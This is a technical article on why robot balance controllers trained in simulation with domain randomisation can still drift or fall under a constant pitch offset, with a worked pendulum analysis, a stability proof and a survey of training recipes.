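# Why robot controllers trained with domain randomisation can still depend on a pitch offset

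## Learned balance controllers, domain randomisation and where offsets come from

A balancing robot falls over unless its motors keep correcting it. Two-wheeled machines that stand on their axle are balancing robots, and so are walking bipeds and humanoids. The controller reads the sensors many times a second and turns each set of readings into motor commands. Engineers traditionally derived those commands from the equations of motion, and many still do. In much current work, they instead train a policy, usually a small neural network, to map readings directly to commands. The policy learns by trial and error in a physics simulator, and engineers then copy it onto the real robot.

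No simulator matches its robot exactly. The standard precaution is domain randomisation, in which the training software draws physical parameters such as masses, friction and delays at random so that the policy does not come to depend on any one value. Yet a policy can still drift, lean or fall when its pitch offset changes, even if training varied the offset. This offset is a very simple parameter, a constant difference between the forward or backward tilt that the robot measures and the true lean of its centre of mass from the vertical through its support. It is a nuisance parameter, meaning that it is not part of the task, which is to stay up and move at the commanded speed, and should not change how well the robot performs.

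### Training a policy in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a program scores what the robot does, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. *Robust Fall Recovery for Armless Bipedal-Wheeled Robots via Force-Guided Learning* (Hou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train a policy for a robot that stands on two wheeled legs and has no arms to catch itself, which is fairly close to the textbook inverted pendulum. The policy updates its commands 50 times a second. Its current readings consist of 34 numbers: the body's rate of turn, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the user's commands, the joint angles and speeds, and the policy's own previous action. It also receives a compressed summary of recent readings, so it has memory, unlike a policy that acts on the current readings alone.

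The controller receives tilt as the direction of gravity relative to the body. This direction lies along the body's vertical axis when the body is level, and leaning adds a component perpendicular to that axis, equal to the sine of the lean angle. Both the gravity direction and the rate of turn come from the inertial measurement unit (IMU), a chip that combines accelerometers and gyroscopes.

The policy usually outputs target joint angles. In *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compute each target by adding the policy's scaled output to a fixed default angle, and a simple spring-and-damper loop at the joint then produces the torque. A policy that outputs zeros therefore still commands a posture, and the default angles determine where that posture puts the robot's weight.

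Hou and colleagues' reward is the sum of about fifteen terms. While the robot is driving, the largest positive term is 7.0 · exp(−8.3 ‖v − v_cmd‖²), where v is the horizontal velocity and v_cmd the commanded one. A penalty of ten times the horizontal component of gravity discourages tilting the body, and smaller penalties discourage large torques, jerky commands and unusual joint angles. A robot that should be standing still but rolls at 0.1 m/s still earns 92 per cent of the velocity term's maximum, so slow drift reduces the reward only slightly.

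The usual learning algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Thousands of simulated copies of the robot run in parallel, with a little randomness added to every command. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each state. PPO makes commands that turn out better than this estimate more likely, and limits the size of each update so that the policy does not change abruptly. In *CROSSBFM*, Do, Phuong and colleagues (2026) ran 4,096 simulated humanoids for about 2.9 billion control steps, or nearly two years of robot time, in under ten hours on one graphics card. Their critic receives the true values of the randomised parameters but the policy does not, and only the policy is transferred to the robot.

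That speed is most of the reason for training in simulation. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, estimate that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions. On hardware, that would mean months of continuous running, with wear, falls and a person on hand to pick the robot up. They also point out that a simulator exposes the robot's true state, so the program can compute rewards from it. A sensor error such as an offset therefore lowers the reward only through the motion it causes.

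### Domain randomisation

A policy that has met only one simulator tends to exploit the peculiarities of that simulator. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, define the remedy as a change of objective. Write ξ for the list of parameters that fixes one version of the simulator, p(ξ) for the distribution from which the software draws them, and J(θ, ξ) for the total discounted reward that a policy with weights θ can expect in that version. Ordinary training maximises J(θ, ξ) for a single ξ. Domain randomisation maximises the average

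J(θ) = E_{ξ ∼ p(ξ)} [ J(θ, ξ) ].

For most parameters, p is uniform over an interval called the randomisation range. If a recipe includes a pitch offset, it is an entry in ξ like any other.

Bao and colleagues describe the hope that a broad enough distribution will include the real robot, so the policy should work on hardware without further training. Ranges that are too narrow exclude the real robot, while very wide ones can make the policy overly cautious or unstable, or make the control problem intractable. They say that choosing the ranges is heuristic and scales poorly.

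How often the software redraws a parameter matters a good deal. According to Muratore and colleagues, most work draws once per episode, meaning one attempt at the task, "without a rigorous theoretical justification". Redrawing at every time step would greatly increase the variance of the training signal. It can also break the physics; for example, if the blocks in a simulated stack change size during a run, the stack moves by itself. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), a study of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, fixes its sampled values at the start of each episode. Do and colleagues draw once per simulated robot, when the simulation starts, which produces thousands of slightly different humanoids. In both schemes the parameter stays constant for a whole attempt (10 seconds for Do and colleagues), as a manufacturing error does on a real machine.

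### Where a pitch offset comes from

To stand still, a robot has to keep its centre of mass over its support, which is the wheel axle or the area under the feet. It normally has no sensor that measures this directly, so its policy relies on a tilt reading, joint angles and what it learned from the simulator's model of where the mass sits. An error in the tilt reading, the joint angles or the model can produce a pitch offset.

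A pitch offset can come from the IMU. If the chip is tilted one degree in pitch relative to the body, it reads one degree when the body is level. A well-mounted chip can also have an offset if its accelerometer is biased. At rest, the accelerometer measures the direction of gravity, 9.81 m/s², so a constant error of 0.1 m/s² along the fore-and-aft axis shifts the apparent vertical by 0.1/9.81 radians, or about 0.6°.

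Joint encoders measure angles from a zero set during assembly or calibration. If both hip zeros of a humanoid are off by 0.01 radians (about 0.6°), the torso can be level, and be measured as level, while the legs slant slightly. With legs 0.7 m long, the feet end up 7 mm in front of or behind the position implied by the joint readings.

Fitting a heavier battery or hanging a payload on the front moves the robot's centre of mass, which may never have matched the design file. If the centre of mass is at height h above the axle, a horizontal shift of Δx changes the angle at which the robot balances by roughly Δx/h radians. For example, a shift of one centimetre at a height of half a metre changes the angle by a little over one degree.

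A tilted IMU corrupts the tilt reading, while a shifted centre of mass changes the robot's mechanics. But in quiet standing, both make the robot balance at a different tilt reading than it did in the nominal simulator. If this isn't corrected, it usually causes a steady drift or a standing lean.

In their table of quantities to measure before training, Bao and colleagues list the centre of mass and payload under inertia, and sensor bias and extrinsic calibration (the position and angle at which a sensor sits on the body) under sensing. They also advise simulating sensor bias, within plausible limits, alongside noise and delay.

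### A constant offset is not noise

Much of the simulated sensor error in published recipes is noise, meaning that the software adds a new random number to a reading at each step. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) adds zero-mean uniform noise of up to 0.05 to the gravity direction, equivalent to just under 3° of lean, and up to 0.01 radians to the joint angles. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) adds observation noise to simulate sensor imperfections, with the stated aim of keeping the policy from relying on overly precise estimates.

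Random noise in the tilt readings largely cancels over an episode, but an offset does not, because it pushes the robot the same way at every step. Do and colleagues add noise of ±0.1 to the roll and pitch readings. They give no unit, but if it is radians, a single reading can be wrong by almost 6°. Averaged over the 500 steps of an episode, the error would have a standard deviation of 0.1/√(3 × 500) radians, or about 0.15°. Hardly any training episode would then have a mean tilt error above half a degree, while a one-degree offset would keep its full size. The body's inertia does much of this averaging, since errors that push the robot forward are soon followed by errors that push it back.

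So a policy that has learned to tolerate ±6° of noise may have had almost no practice with a constant error of 1°. Training with noise encourages the policy to react less sharply to any single tilt reading, but not to allow for readings that are all wrong in the same direction. Some training recipes use errors that fall between random noise and a constant offset. *HuB* (2025), on extreme balancing poses for humanoids, uses IMU noise that wanders for a while before it decays back towards zero.

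Muratore and colleagues credit Jakobi and colleagues with what was arguably the first transfer of a robot controller from simulation to hardware, in 1995, using random noise added to sensors and actuators. Recent methods differ, according to Muratore and colleagues, by varying the simulator's parameters directly. For tilt sensing, a fair number of current methods still do roughly what was done in 1995 and add random noise to the sensor readings.

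### What current recipes vary

Of the four recipes compared here, only *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) lists a constant IMU error. *BeamDojo* (2025), which trains humanoids to walk on beams and stepping stones, is more typical because it combines tilt noise with a shift of the centre of mass.

| Recipe | Centre-of-mass shift | Joint-zero bias | Noise on the tilt reading | Constant IMU error |
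|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, wheeled biped | ±0.02 m fore and aft | – | – | – |
| Do and colleagues, humanoids | ±0.025 m fore and aft | ±0.01 rad | ±0.1 on roll and pitch | – |
| *BeamDojo*, humanoid | ±0.05 m | ±0.05 rad (as "actuator offset") | ±0.05 on gravity direction | – |
| *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* | ±0.05 m | ±0.01 rad | – | ±0.1 m/s² (accelerometer), ±0.005 rad/s (gyroscope) |

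*A dash means that the recipe's list of randomised quantities has no such entry.*

The accelerometer range in the last row is equivalent to about ±0.6° of tilt if the robot finds the vertical from its accelerometer and the software holds the value fixed for an episode. This is the closest any entry in this group comes to a randomised IMU tilt, and it is small compared with the tilt a careless mounting can cause. Some training recipes do include constant tilts for other sensors. *SSR* (2026), a recipe for humanoids that walk with a depth camera, rotates the camera by up to 1° either way but has no matching entry for the IMU.

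Nearly every paper shifts the centre of mass during training, so most policies train on one kind of pitch offset. The size of that offset is harder to determine because the shift usually applies to a single part, such as the pelvis or torso. If that part carries half the robot's mass and the overall centre of mass is 0.7 m above the ground, the ±0.025 m fore-and-aft shift used by Do and colleagues is equivalent to about ±1° of lean. They allow twice as much shift sideways, where it doesn't affect pitch. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Asynchronous Upper-body Task-space Trajectory Tracking Policy for Humanoid Robots*, shift the base's centre of mass by up to 0.1 m, or about ±4° of lean on the same assumptions.

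For joint zeros, ±0.01 radians is close to a convention, and Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also use it. But Wang and colleagues say that they took their settings from earlier work, and their ranges for the centre of mass, the joints and the random pushes are identical to those of Do and colleagues, so the shared figure should not be counted as independent agreement about how large such errors are. *ViLoMan* (2026), on humanoids that walk and handle objects, keeps ±0.01 radians for errors in the joint readings but adds a bias of up to ±0.1 radians to the lower-body joint targets.

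Both Do and colleagues and Liu and colleagues train their policies with domain randomisation but switch it off when they evaluate them in simulation. The 99 per cent success rate that Liu and colleagues report for their main controller therefore applies to a robot with perfect joint zeros and its centre of mass exactly where the model has it. In their hardware trials, the robot completed 60 of 70 without a fall, with whatever offset it had. But they did not vary that offset between trials, so the result cannot show how performance changes with it.

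## A balancing robot with a pitch offset, worked by hand

For a two-wheeled balancing robot, a page of algebra is enough to work out how much harm a pitch offset does.

### The model and its single offset

Seen from the side, the robot is a mass on a light rod of length ℓ, hinged at the wheel axle. Let θ be the lean of the centre of mass from the vertical, positive forwards. Let v be the speed of the wheels along the floor and u their acceleration, which the controller commands. Gravity pulls a leaning robot further over, while accelerating the wheels in the direction of the lean brings the axle back under the mass. For small angles in radians,

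θ'' = (gθ − u)/ℓ and v' = u,

where a prime means rate of change and g is 9.81 m/s². If the wheels do nothing, the lean grows exponentially, and with ℓ = 0.5 m it doubles about every 0.16 seconds. Holding a constant lean θ takes a constant acceleration gθ, which no robot can keep up for long. So the robot can stand still, or roll at a steady speed, only when θ is zero.

The controller doesn't receive θ. It receives φ = θ + b, where b is the pitch offset.

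Two of the causes described earlier, a tilted IMU and a misplaced centre of mass, enter the equations only through b. Let β be the tilt of the body, measured along the axis that the designer meant to be upright. An IMU tilted by m relative to the body reads φ = β + m. If the centre of mass lies at an angle c forward of the design axis, as seen from the axle, its lean is θ = β + c. Eliminating β gives φ = θ + m − c, and therefore

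b = m − c.

A chip tilted 1° forwards produces the same readings and motion as a centre of mass 1° too far back. If the chip and the centre of mass are both 1° forward, the errors cancel in the reading, which is zero when the robot balances with its body leaning 1° backwards. *OmBURo* (2020) describes a robot that balances on a single omnidirectional wheel, and attributes the nonzero angles at which the robot settled to a combination of IMU bias and a shifted centre of mass.

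On a small robot, c can be large. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, use a two-wheeled robot that is 14 cm tall, with its body's centre of mass only 1 cm above the axle. Moving that centre of mass forwards by 1 mm changes the robot's balance angle by 0.1 radians, or almost 6°.

The effects of m and c on the reward can still differ, because a simulator usually scores the true tilt of the body, β. A robot that stands still has θ = 0 and so β = −c. A tilted chip therefore doesn't lower the reward, but a shifted centre of mass lowers it at every step, however well the robot balances.

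The size of this effect depends on the reward. *Gym2Real* (Backhouse, Gourlay and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy trained for a home-built two-wheeled robot. The final reward function gave 1 − tanh 8|β| − 0.05 tanh 2|v| at each step, in the notation used here and with absolute-value bars that the printed formula omits. A body tilt of 1° lowers the reward by 0.14, while the speed penalty never exceeds 0.05. If c is 1°, the robot therefore scores better by keeping its body upright and accelerating at 0.17 m/s² than by standing still. It can keep this up for several seconds, which may be most of a short episode. If the same b comes from a tilted chip, standing still scores best.

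An earlier version of their reward, 1 − β² − 0.05|v|, had the opposite weakness. A tilt of 2.5° reduced the reward by only 0.002, and Backhouse and colleagues found that the simulated robot often stayed tilted to keep its speed down. They don't explain how it could hold the tilt. One possibility is that its centre of mass was forward of the design axis, since its electronics sit on the front.

### From offset to drift

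Take the simplest controller that can balance the model and control its speed:

u = k₁φ + k₂φ' + k₃v.

The offset is constant, so it drops out of φ'. Once the robot has settled, θ, θ' and u are all zero and φ equals b. The controller equation becomes 0 = k₁b + k₃v, which gives the standing drift

v* = −k₁b/k₃.

The robot settles at this speed only if the controller is stable. Substituting the controller into the equations of motion and looking for solutions that grow or shrink as e^(st) gives

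ℓs³ + (k₂ − ℓk₃)s² + (k₁ − g)s + gk₃ = 0.

Disturbances die away if every root s has a negative real part. The standard Routh–Hurwitz test for a cubic requires all four coefficients to be positive and the product of the middle two to exceed the product of the outer two. After some rearrangement, this amounts to

k₁ > g and 0 < k₃ < k₂(k₁ − g)/(ℓk₁).

The first condition means that the wheels must accelerate hard enough to overtake a falling mass. The sign of k₃ is positive, so a robot that is already rolling forwards accelerates further forwards. This is counterintuitive but correct, because the robot has to lean back to stop, and to lean back it must first drive its wheels ahead of its mass.

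For a robot with ℓ = 0.5 m, the gains k₁ = 30, k₂ = 8 and k₃ = 3 satisfy both conditions easily, since k₃ could be as high as about 10.8. Disturbances largely die out within about two seconds. An offset of 1° is 0.0175 radians, so the robot drifts at 30 × 0.0175/3, or about 0.17 m/s.

The robot reaches that speed by first moving in the opposite direction. Suppose it starts upright and at rest with b = +1°. The reading indicates a forward lean that isn't there, so the wheels accelerate forwards at 0.52 m/s². This tips the mass backwards, and the wheels then have to reverse to get back under it. The robot ends up exactly upright, rolling backwards at about ten metres a minute.

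Since b does not appear in the cubic, the offset does not change this controller's stability. The robot recovers from a push as well as it would without the offset, but it returns to the wrong speed. A test that counts only falls would not detect this error.

Retuning reduces the drift only up to a point. With k₁ and k₂ as above, raising k₃ to the edge of instability brings the drift down to 0.05 m/s per degree. More generally, the second stability condition means that k₁/k₃ is always greater than ℓk₁²/(k₂(k₁ − g)). That expression is smallest at k₁ = 2g, so for every stable choice of k₁ and k₃

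|v*| > 4gℓ|b|/k₂.

With k₂ = 8 this floor is 0.043 m/s per degree. Only a larger k₂ lowers it, but that also amplifies noise in the measured pitch rate and reduces the delay the controller can tolerate.

### Adding wheel position

The wheel encoders also show how far the robot has rolled. Add this distance x to the controller with a gain k₄:

u = k₁φ + k₂φ' + k₃v + k₄x.

A steady drift is no longer possible, because x would keep growing and the command would grow with it. The robot comes to rest where k₁b + k₄x = 0, at

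x* = −k₁b/k₄.

With k₄ = 2 and the other gains unchanged, the controller is still stable, and an offset of 1° makes the robot stand 0.26 m from where it should be. The error is now a fixed distance, which is usually a good trade for a robot meant to stay in place. Position is the integral of speed, so feeding it back is a simple case of integral action on the speed error.

### No smooth memoryless policy stands still at every offset

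No memoryless, smooth policy can keep the robot still for every offset within the randomisation range. This is true even of a neural network, which can represent nonlinear rules and is much more flexible than a linear formula.

The same reading can require two different commands. Suppose that φ is 1° while the pitch rate and speed are zero. If there is no offset, the robot is leaning 1° forwards and its wheels must accelerate, but if the offset is 1°, the robot is upright and the wheels should stay still. A real lean soon produces a pitch rate that the policy can react to, but the proof shows that this reaction isn't enough.

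The policy is u = π(φ, φ', v), where π is differentiable, and we assume it can keep the robot standing still at every offset in some interval.

1. A robot standing still with offset b has the readings φ = b, φ' = 0 and v = 0, and its wheels must not accelerate. So π(b, 0, 0) = 0.
2. This is true for every b in the interval, so π stays at zero as φ varies across it. Its slope in φ is therefore zero there.
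3. Very close to standing still, the policy behaves like the linear controller above, with k₁, k₂ and k₃ equal to its slopes in φ, φ' and v. Since k₁ = 0, the coefficient of s in the cubic is −g.
4. If no root had a positive real part, the coefficients could not have opposite signs. The leading coefficient ℓ is positive and −g is negative, so at least one root has a positive real part, and even a tiny disturbance grows.

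So the robot can stay at rest under this policy only if nothing disturbs it. Feedback from pitch rate can slow the fall. With k₂ = 8 and no speed feedback, the lean still doubles, but every 0.6 seconds instead of every 0.16.

The same argument applies to a policy that also reads wheel position, if it has to stand on the same spot at every offset. With k₁ = 0, the equation for s then has the coefficients −g − ℓk₄ and gk₄, at least one of which is negative for any k₄. A policy that reads wheel position can therefore stand still only if it stands in a different place for each offset, as the linear controller does.

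Many networks are not strictly smooth. A network built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs, is made of flat pieces joined at creases. The proof still applies inside each flat piece. It could fail only if creases ran exactly along the line φ' = 0, v = 0 for the whole interval, and ordinary training has no particular tendency to produce such creases.

Domain randomisation doesn't change this result. It changes the score training uses to choose a policy, but every candidate is still a function of the same three readings. Widening the range of b, enlarging the network or training for longer can't produce a policy that does what the proof rules out. Even if the software draws a value of b for each episode and the reward penalises any motion, the robot will still move under the best memoryless policy at almost every value of b.

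Some memoryless policies stay upright across the range of offsets. The linear controller, for example, does not fall at any offset in the idealised model. So training with a randomised offset can teach a memoryless policy not to fall, even though it cannot teach it to stand still.

Training can determine the offset at which a nonlinear policy has zero drift, but it cannot remove the drift at every offset. Suppose the policy settles at a speed v*(b) that changes continuously with b. Then π(b, 0, v*(b)) = 0, and differentiating with respect to b gives dv*/db = −k₁/k₃, where k₁ and k₃ are the policy's slopes at that point. The floor on the linear controller's drift therefore applies to the slope of v*. If the policy's slope in pitch rate never exceeds K, its speed must change by more than 8gℓB/K across offsets from −B to +B, so the drift exceeds 4gℓB/K at one end or the other. For ℓ = 0.5 m,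 K = 8 and offsets of ±4°, the drift at one end exceeds 0.17 m/s.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is a limit on the wheels, so its robot can drift as fast as the formula requires. Upkie, an open-source wheeled biped, comes with a pendulum model for testing controllers, whose default limits are 1 m/s for speed and 10 m/s² for acceleration. With the worked gains, the drift reaches 1 m/s at an offset of 0.1 radians, or 5.7°. A 1° offset therefore only causes drift, but at 6° the wheels cannot go fast enough to stay under the mass, and the robot falls. Pushes and start-up transients also use some of the available speed, so falls may begin at smaller offsets.

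Motors and gears also behave badly near zero, where a standing robot spends its time. Detailleur and colleagues include a dead band, a range of small voltages that produce no torque, in the nonlinear model of their robot. They also mention backlash in the gears, and they limit each motor to 2 volts, so no controller can recover from every starting position. With a small offset, a dead band is likely to make the robot rock slowly rather than stand still, because the mass begins to fall when there is no torque and the motors must eventually respond. *OmBURo* reports that its robot, when told to hold its position, traced a figure of eight within a circle about 4.5 cm across, but this measurement does not show the cause.

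The mass on a rod also ignores the torque with which the motors push back on the body. The equations of Detailleur and colleagues include it, and for small angles they reduce to

θ'' = (gθ − γu)/ℓ', with γ = 1 + rM/(mh).

Here r is the wheel radius, m the body's mass, h the height of its centre of mass above the axle and ℓ' a corrected length. M is the robot's total mass plus an allowance for the inertia of the spinning wheels. The condition k₁ > g becomes k₁ > g/γ. With the published dimensions, the threshold falls from 9.8 to about 6.9 for Backhouse and colleagues' robot, and to about 1.7 for Detailleur and colleagues' much squatter one. The threshold is always positive, so the proof still holds. The drift formula doesn't change, because it depends only on the readings at which the policy commands no acceleration.

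The model assumes that φ is exactly the lean plus a constant and that the pitch rate is correct. If the gyroscope has a constant bias w, the drift becomes −(k₁b + k₂w)/k₃. With the worked gains, the largest accelerometer bias in the gear-driven humanoid recipe described earlier would by itself cause a drift of about 0.10 m/s, and the largest gyroscope bias about 0.013 m/s. Some controllers instead calculate the rate from the angle. *Bias Propagation and Estimation in Homogeneous Differentiators* shows that, for a pendulum balanced by an internal flywheel, a biased angle sensor then also corrupts the velocity estimate and compromises balance.

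The filter that combines the accelerometer and gyroscope readings also adds errors. Backhouse and colleagues tried one that left ±3° of noise in the steady reading and made the robot severely unstable. They replaced it with one that converged slowly at angles above 5°. While that filter is converging, the difference between the reading and the true lean changes, so the algebra above applies only after it has converged.

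### Upkie's hand-written and learned balancers

*Upkie open source wheeled biped robot* (Caron, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues) includes both a hand-written and a learned balancer for the same machine. With its legs straight, Upkie behaves like a wheeled inverted pendulum in the fore-and-aft plane, so it matches the model well.

Upkie's hand-written controller, the *PID balancer*, sets the wheel velocity from the current and accumulated errors in the pitch of the robot's head and the distance rolled. Differentiating this velocity command gives an equivalent controller that commands acceleration. The current pitch error becomes a pitch-rate term, and the accumulated pitch error becomes a pitch term. pyrcf, a Python library with a port of this controller, documents the equivalence and gives default gains of 20 for pitch, 10 for pitch rate, 5 for speed and 2 for position.

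These gains are described as normalised in the library. If they are in the units used here, they can go straight into the model. The controller is then stable at a height of 0.58 m, which Upkie's developers use as the control point for their other balancers. A 1° offset would make the robot stand about 0.17 m from its target. Without the position term, it would drift at about 0.07 m/s, less than half the drift in the worked example, because its pitch gain is smaller relative to its speed gain. Both figures are predictions, and Upkie's documentation has no measurements of either. It does describe a balancer that is meant to stay around the same spot, which is consistent with position feedback.

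Upkie's *PPO balancer* is a feedforward network trained by reinforcement learning. The project's post *Reinforcement learning on Upkie* presents a policy trained in simulation and running on the real robot. In the current software, the Upkie pendulum environment supplies pitch, wheel position, pitch rate and wheel speed, and takes a ground velocity as the command.

Memory is more useful because the policy commands velocity. If the wheels follow their command immediately, a policy that sets velocity in proportion to pitch has v = aφ, and so u = aφ'. The wheels' acceleration then depends only on pitch rate, so the policy cannot balance the robot even without an offset. The policy needs to command the present speed plus a small change, which amounts to commanding an acceleration. Upkie's changelog records several steps in that direction. In October 2023 the developers added the previous command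 to the policy's observations and a penalty on commanded accelerations to its reward. In December they added an optional wrapper that treats the network's output as a rate of change.

A policy that receives its previous command has a little memory, even if the network is feedforward. The proof about memoryless policies therefore doesn't apply to this version of the learned balancer. This version also receives wheel position, so it could respond to an offset as the hand-written balancer does, by standing in a slightly different place.

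The changelog, which runs to March 2024, lists random starting poses, noise on observations and actions, and a filter that imitates delay, but no randomised pitch offset, so the policy may not have trained with one. Upkie's simulator can add constant accelerometer and gyroscope biases, but both default to zero. The project's 2026 documentation describes the PPO balancer as a legacy training environment, and Upkie's standard balancer is now a model predictive controller, which uses a model of the robot to plan ahead.

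| Balancer | Readings | Command | Effect of a constant 1° offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | pitch, pitch rate, speed | acceleration | drift of 0.17 m/s (calculated) |
| Worked example with position | the same, plus position | acceleration | stands 0.26 m away (calculated) |
| Upkie, hand-written | pitch and wheel odometry | velocity | stands about 0.17 m away (calculated from pyrcf's gains) |
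| Upkie, learned (late 2023) | pitch, pitch rate, speed, position, previous command | velocity | no published measurement |
| Backhouse and colleagues, learned | pitch, velocity | velocity | no published measurement |

### Evidence from learned policies

The obvious test is to vary a learned balancer's pitch offset and record the robot's drift and falls at each value. No one seems to have published such a test. The closest evidence comes from an offset in a different reading and from a robot whose builders removed its offset.

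In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) added a constant to the sideways velocity reading that a four-legged robot's learned controller received. When the constant was positive, the robot moved in the negative direction at a matching speed, which brought the reading back to zero. The same happens in the pendulum model if the speed reading has an error e. The controller acts on v + e, so the robot settles at v = −e whatever the gains are. Xie and colleagues deliberately used such offsets to cancel estimator drift and to steer the robot sideways, which they had never explicitly trained it to do.

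This supports the general picture, in which a policy drives a biased reading to the value it had in training and the difference shows up in the robot's motion. It doesn't test the pitch formula, because a velocity error passes into the motion one for one, while a pitch error is multiplied by k₁/k₃, which differs for every trained policy.

The robot used by Backhouse and colleagues had a real offset of about 2.5° in its pitch reading, which would cause a drift of 0.44 m/s with the worked gains. They corrected the reading before it reached the policy and reported no trials without the correction. Their domain randomisation could not easily have covered the offset, because in the comparisons they describe, they multiplied parameters by factors between 0.5 and 1.5. An offset's nominal value is normally zero, and multiplying it by any factor leaves it at zero.

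Even with the correction, the robot did worse than its simulated copy. Backhouse and colleagues tested three policies, each trained with different damping and friction. Starting from upright, the worst lost its balance after about 10 seconds. From a tilt of 13°, two of the three failed in under 10 seconds. In a separate test of policies trained with different starting conditions, every one eventually fell, which Backhouse and colleagues attribute to slow drift in the IMU readings. A growing offset would cause such a fall once the wheels could no longer keep up, but they did not record how the offset changed during a run. They also list sensor delay, gear backlash and uneven motor response as differences between the robot and the simulator.

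## What an invariant in the simulator does and does not imply

Tilting a robot's IMU changes its readings but not the simulated physics, such as how the robot falls. A policy trained in the simulator may still depend on the tilt, because an invariance in the physics, the policy's commands or the robot's performance need not carry over to the other two.

### Four definitions

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split a simulated robot into sensors, actuators and physics, and give each its own parameters. Let s be the physical state, o the readings, a the command and λ the one parameter under study. If the actuators count as part of the physics, one control step is

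o = f(s; λ), a = π(o), s_next = F(s, a; λ).

A tilted chip changes f, and a shifted centre of mass changes F. The four properties below apply over a stated range of λ, with every other parameter fixed.

- Simulator invariance: the physics F and the reward do not depend on λ. The readings may.
- Action invariance: in any given state s, the command π(f(s; λ)) is the same for every λ.
- Performance invariance: J(π, λ) is the same for every λ, where J is a stated measure of how well the robot does the task.
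- Robustness: J(π, λ) stays above a stated level for every λ.

For a policy with memory, o includes earlier readings and commands, so a fair comparison needs the same physical history as well as the same present state.

Simulator invariance and action invariance together imply performance invariance. If two robots start in the same state with different values of λ, they receive the same command and reach the same next state. This repeats at every later step, so both collect the same reward. If that reward is high enough at one value of λ, the policy is robust over the whole range.

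Simulator invariance alone implies neither action invariance nor performance invariance. The balancing robot in the worked example shows this when it has no position feedback and starts upright and at rest, with its chip tilted by 1°. If its control rule used the true lean and speed, it would command no acceleration, which is correct however the chip is tilted. But the rule uses the sensor readings and accelerates the wheels, so action invariance fails. Performance invariance also fails, because the robot ends up drifting at 0.17 m/s.

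Whether this controller is robust depends on how performance is measured and over what range of tilt. It stays upright until the tilt approaches 6°, but it keeps the drift below 0.1 m/s only up to 0.57°. Under the velocity reward of Hou and colleagues, a 1° tilt reduces the reward by 22 per cent of its maximum. A claim that a policy "is robust to IMU tilt" could refer to any of these measures.

A misplaced centre of mass changes the physics and can still cause exactly the same drift, so an invariant in the simulator does not make the drift smaller.

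It can also fail for an IMU tilt. *STRIDE* (2026) trains humanoids with a reward computed only from the IMU, to enable learning on real hardware. There, a tilted IMU could change the reward as well as the readings.

Action invariance is a strong requirement for a balancing policy. If a memoryless policy's only measure of lean is the IMU, it must ignore the pitch reading to give the same command at every tilt, and then the robot falls.

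A policy with another source of tilt information can work without the IMU. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) describes a humanoid walking policy that receives joint readings and its own previous command, but no IMU signal. Tilting the IMU cannot affect its commands, so it has action invariance and performance invariance to IMU tilt by construction. It is still less robust to pushes than a policy with the IMU. The robot recovers, but its body swings further from upright, and if the previous command is also removed from the inputs, it fails to recover at all. Performance invariance means only that J stays the same as λ changes, so J can be low at every λ.

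### When commands and performance come apart

A payload changes the physics, so simulator invariance fails, and the best command usually depends on the load. Suppose a humanoid holds a crouch while carrying a load that requires an extra 10 N·m at the knee. Liu and colleagues give their robot's knee a simulated spring stiffness of about 99, presumably in N·m per radian. To hold the same posture, the policy must move the knee's target angle by about 0.10 radians, or almost 6°. The robot then performs as well as it did without the load, but the policy loses action invariance. An action-invariant policy would leave the target unchanged, and the knee would sag by 6°.

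*Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) gives some evidence that this matters in practice. With an 8 kg payload on a beam 8 cm wide, a policy with no inertial inputs crossed successfully in 41.7 per cent of attempts. Success rose to 62.0 per cent for a policy that also received inertial parameters, and to 78.6 per cent when those parameters were exact. All three had the same height map, commands and low-level controller. The result shows that information about the load helped, which it can only do by changing the commands the policy outputs. It does not establish performance invariance, even for the best of the three.

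So a policy that reacts to a parameter isn't necessarily defective. Reacting to a nuisance parameter that doesn't affect the physics has no such benefit, but it is sometimes harmless. For example, suppose the wheel odometer's zero shifts by 10 cm on the version of the balancing robot that holds its position. With k₄ = 2, the command in any given physical state changes by 0.2 m/s², and the robot rolls 10 cm and stops. Its settled performance is unaffected if the task is to stand still anywhere, but it is 10 cm off if the task is to stand on a mark.

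A policy can also fail because it reacts to input changes that should not affect its actions. In *It's Not Just More Demos*, D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to copy demonstrations from camera images, then changed the lighting, the background and other details that should not alter the correct motion. On a task in which one arm hands a cube to the other, success fell from 96 per cent in the original scene to an average of 30 per cent over 22 altered scenes, and to 4 per cent in the worst. This setting is very different from balancing, since the policy reads images and learned by imitation, but the same logic applies to an IMU tilt, which changes the inputs without changing the correct action.

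### From an invariant simulator to a robust policy

Written out in full, the argument from the simulator to the policy is longer than it first appears.

1. The physics and the reward are the same at every tilt.
2. So one rule, written in terms of the true state, is optimal at every tilt.
3. The policy receives the true state, or can work it out from its readings.
4. That rule is the only optimum, or training prefers it to the others.
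5. Training reaches it.
6. On the real robot, too, the tilt leaves the physics and the task unchanged.
7. So the policy performs equally well at every tilt, and is robust if it performs well at one.

The short version of the argument, "the simulator is invariant, so the trained policy is robust", goes straight from line 1 to line 7. Line 2 does follow from line 1, but lines 3 to 6 are extra premises, and each can be false.

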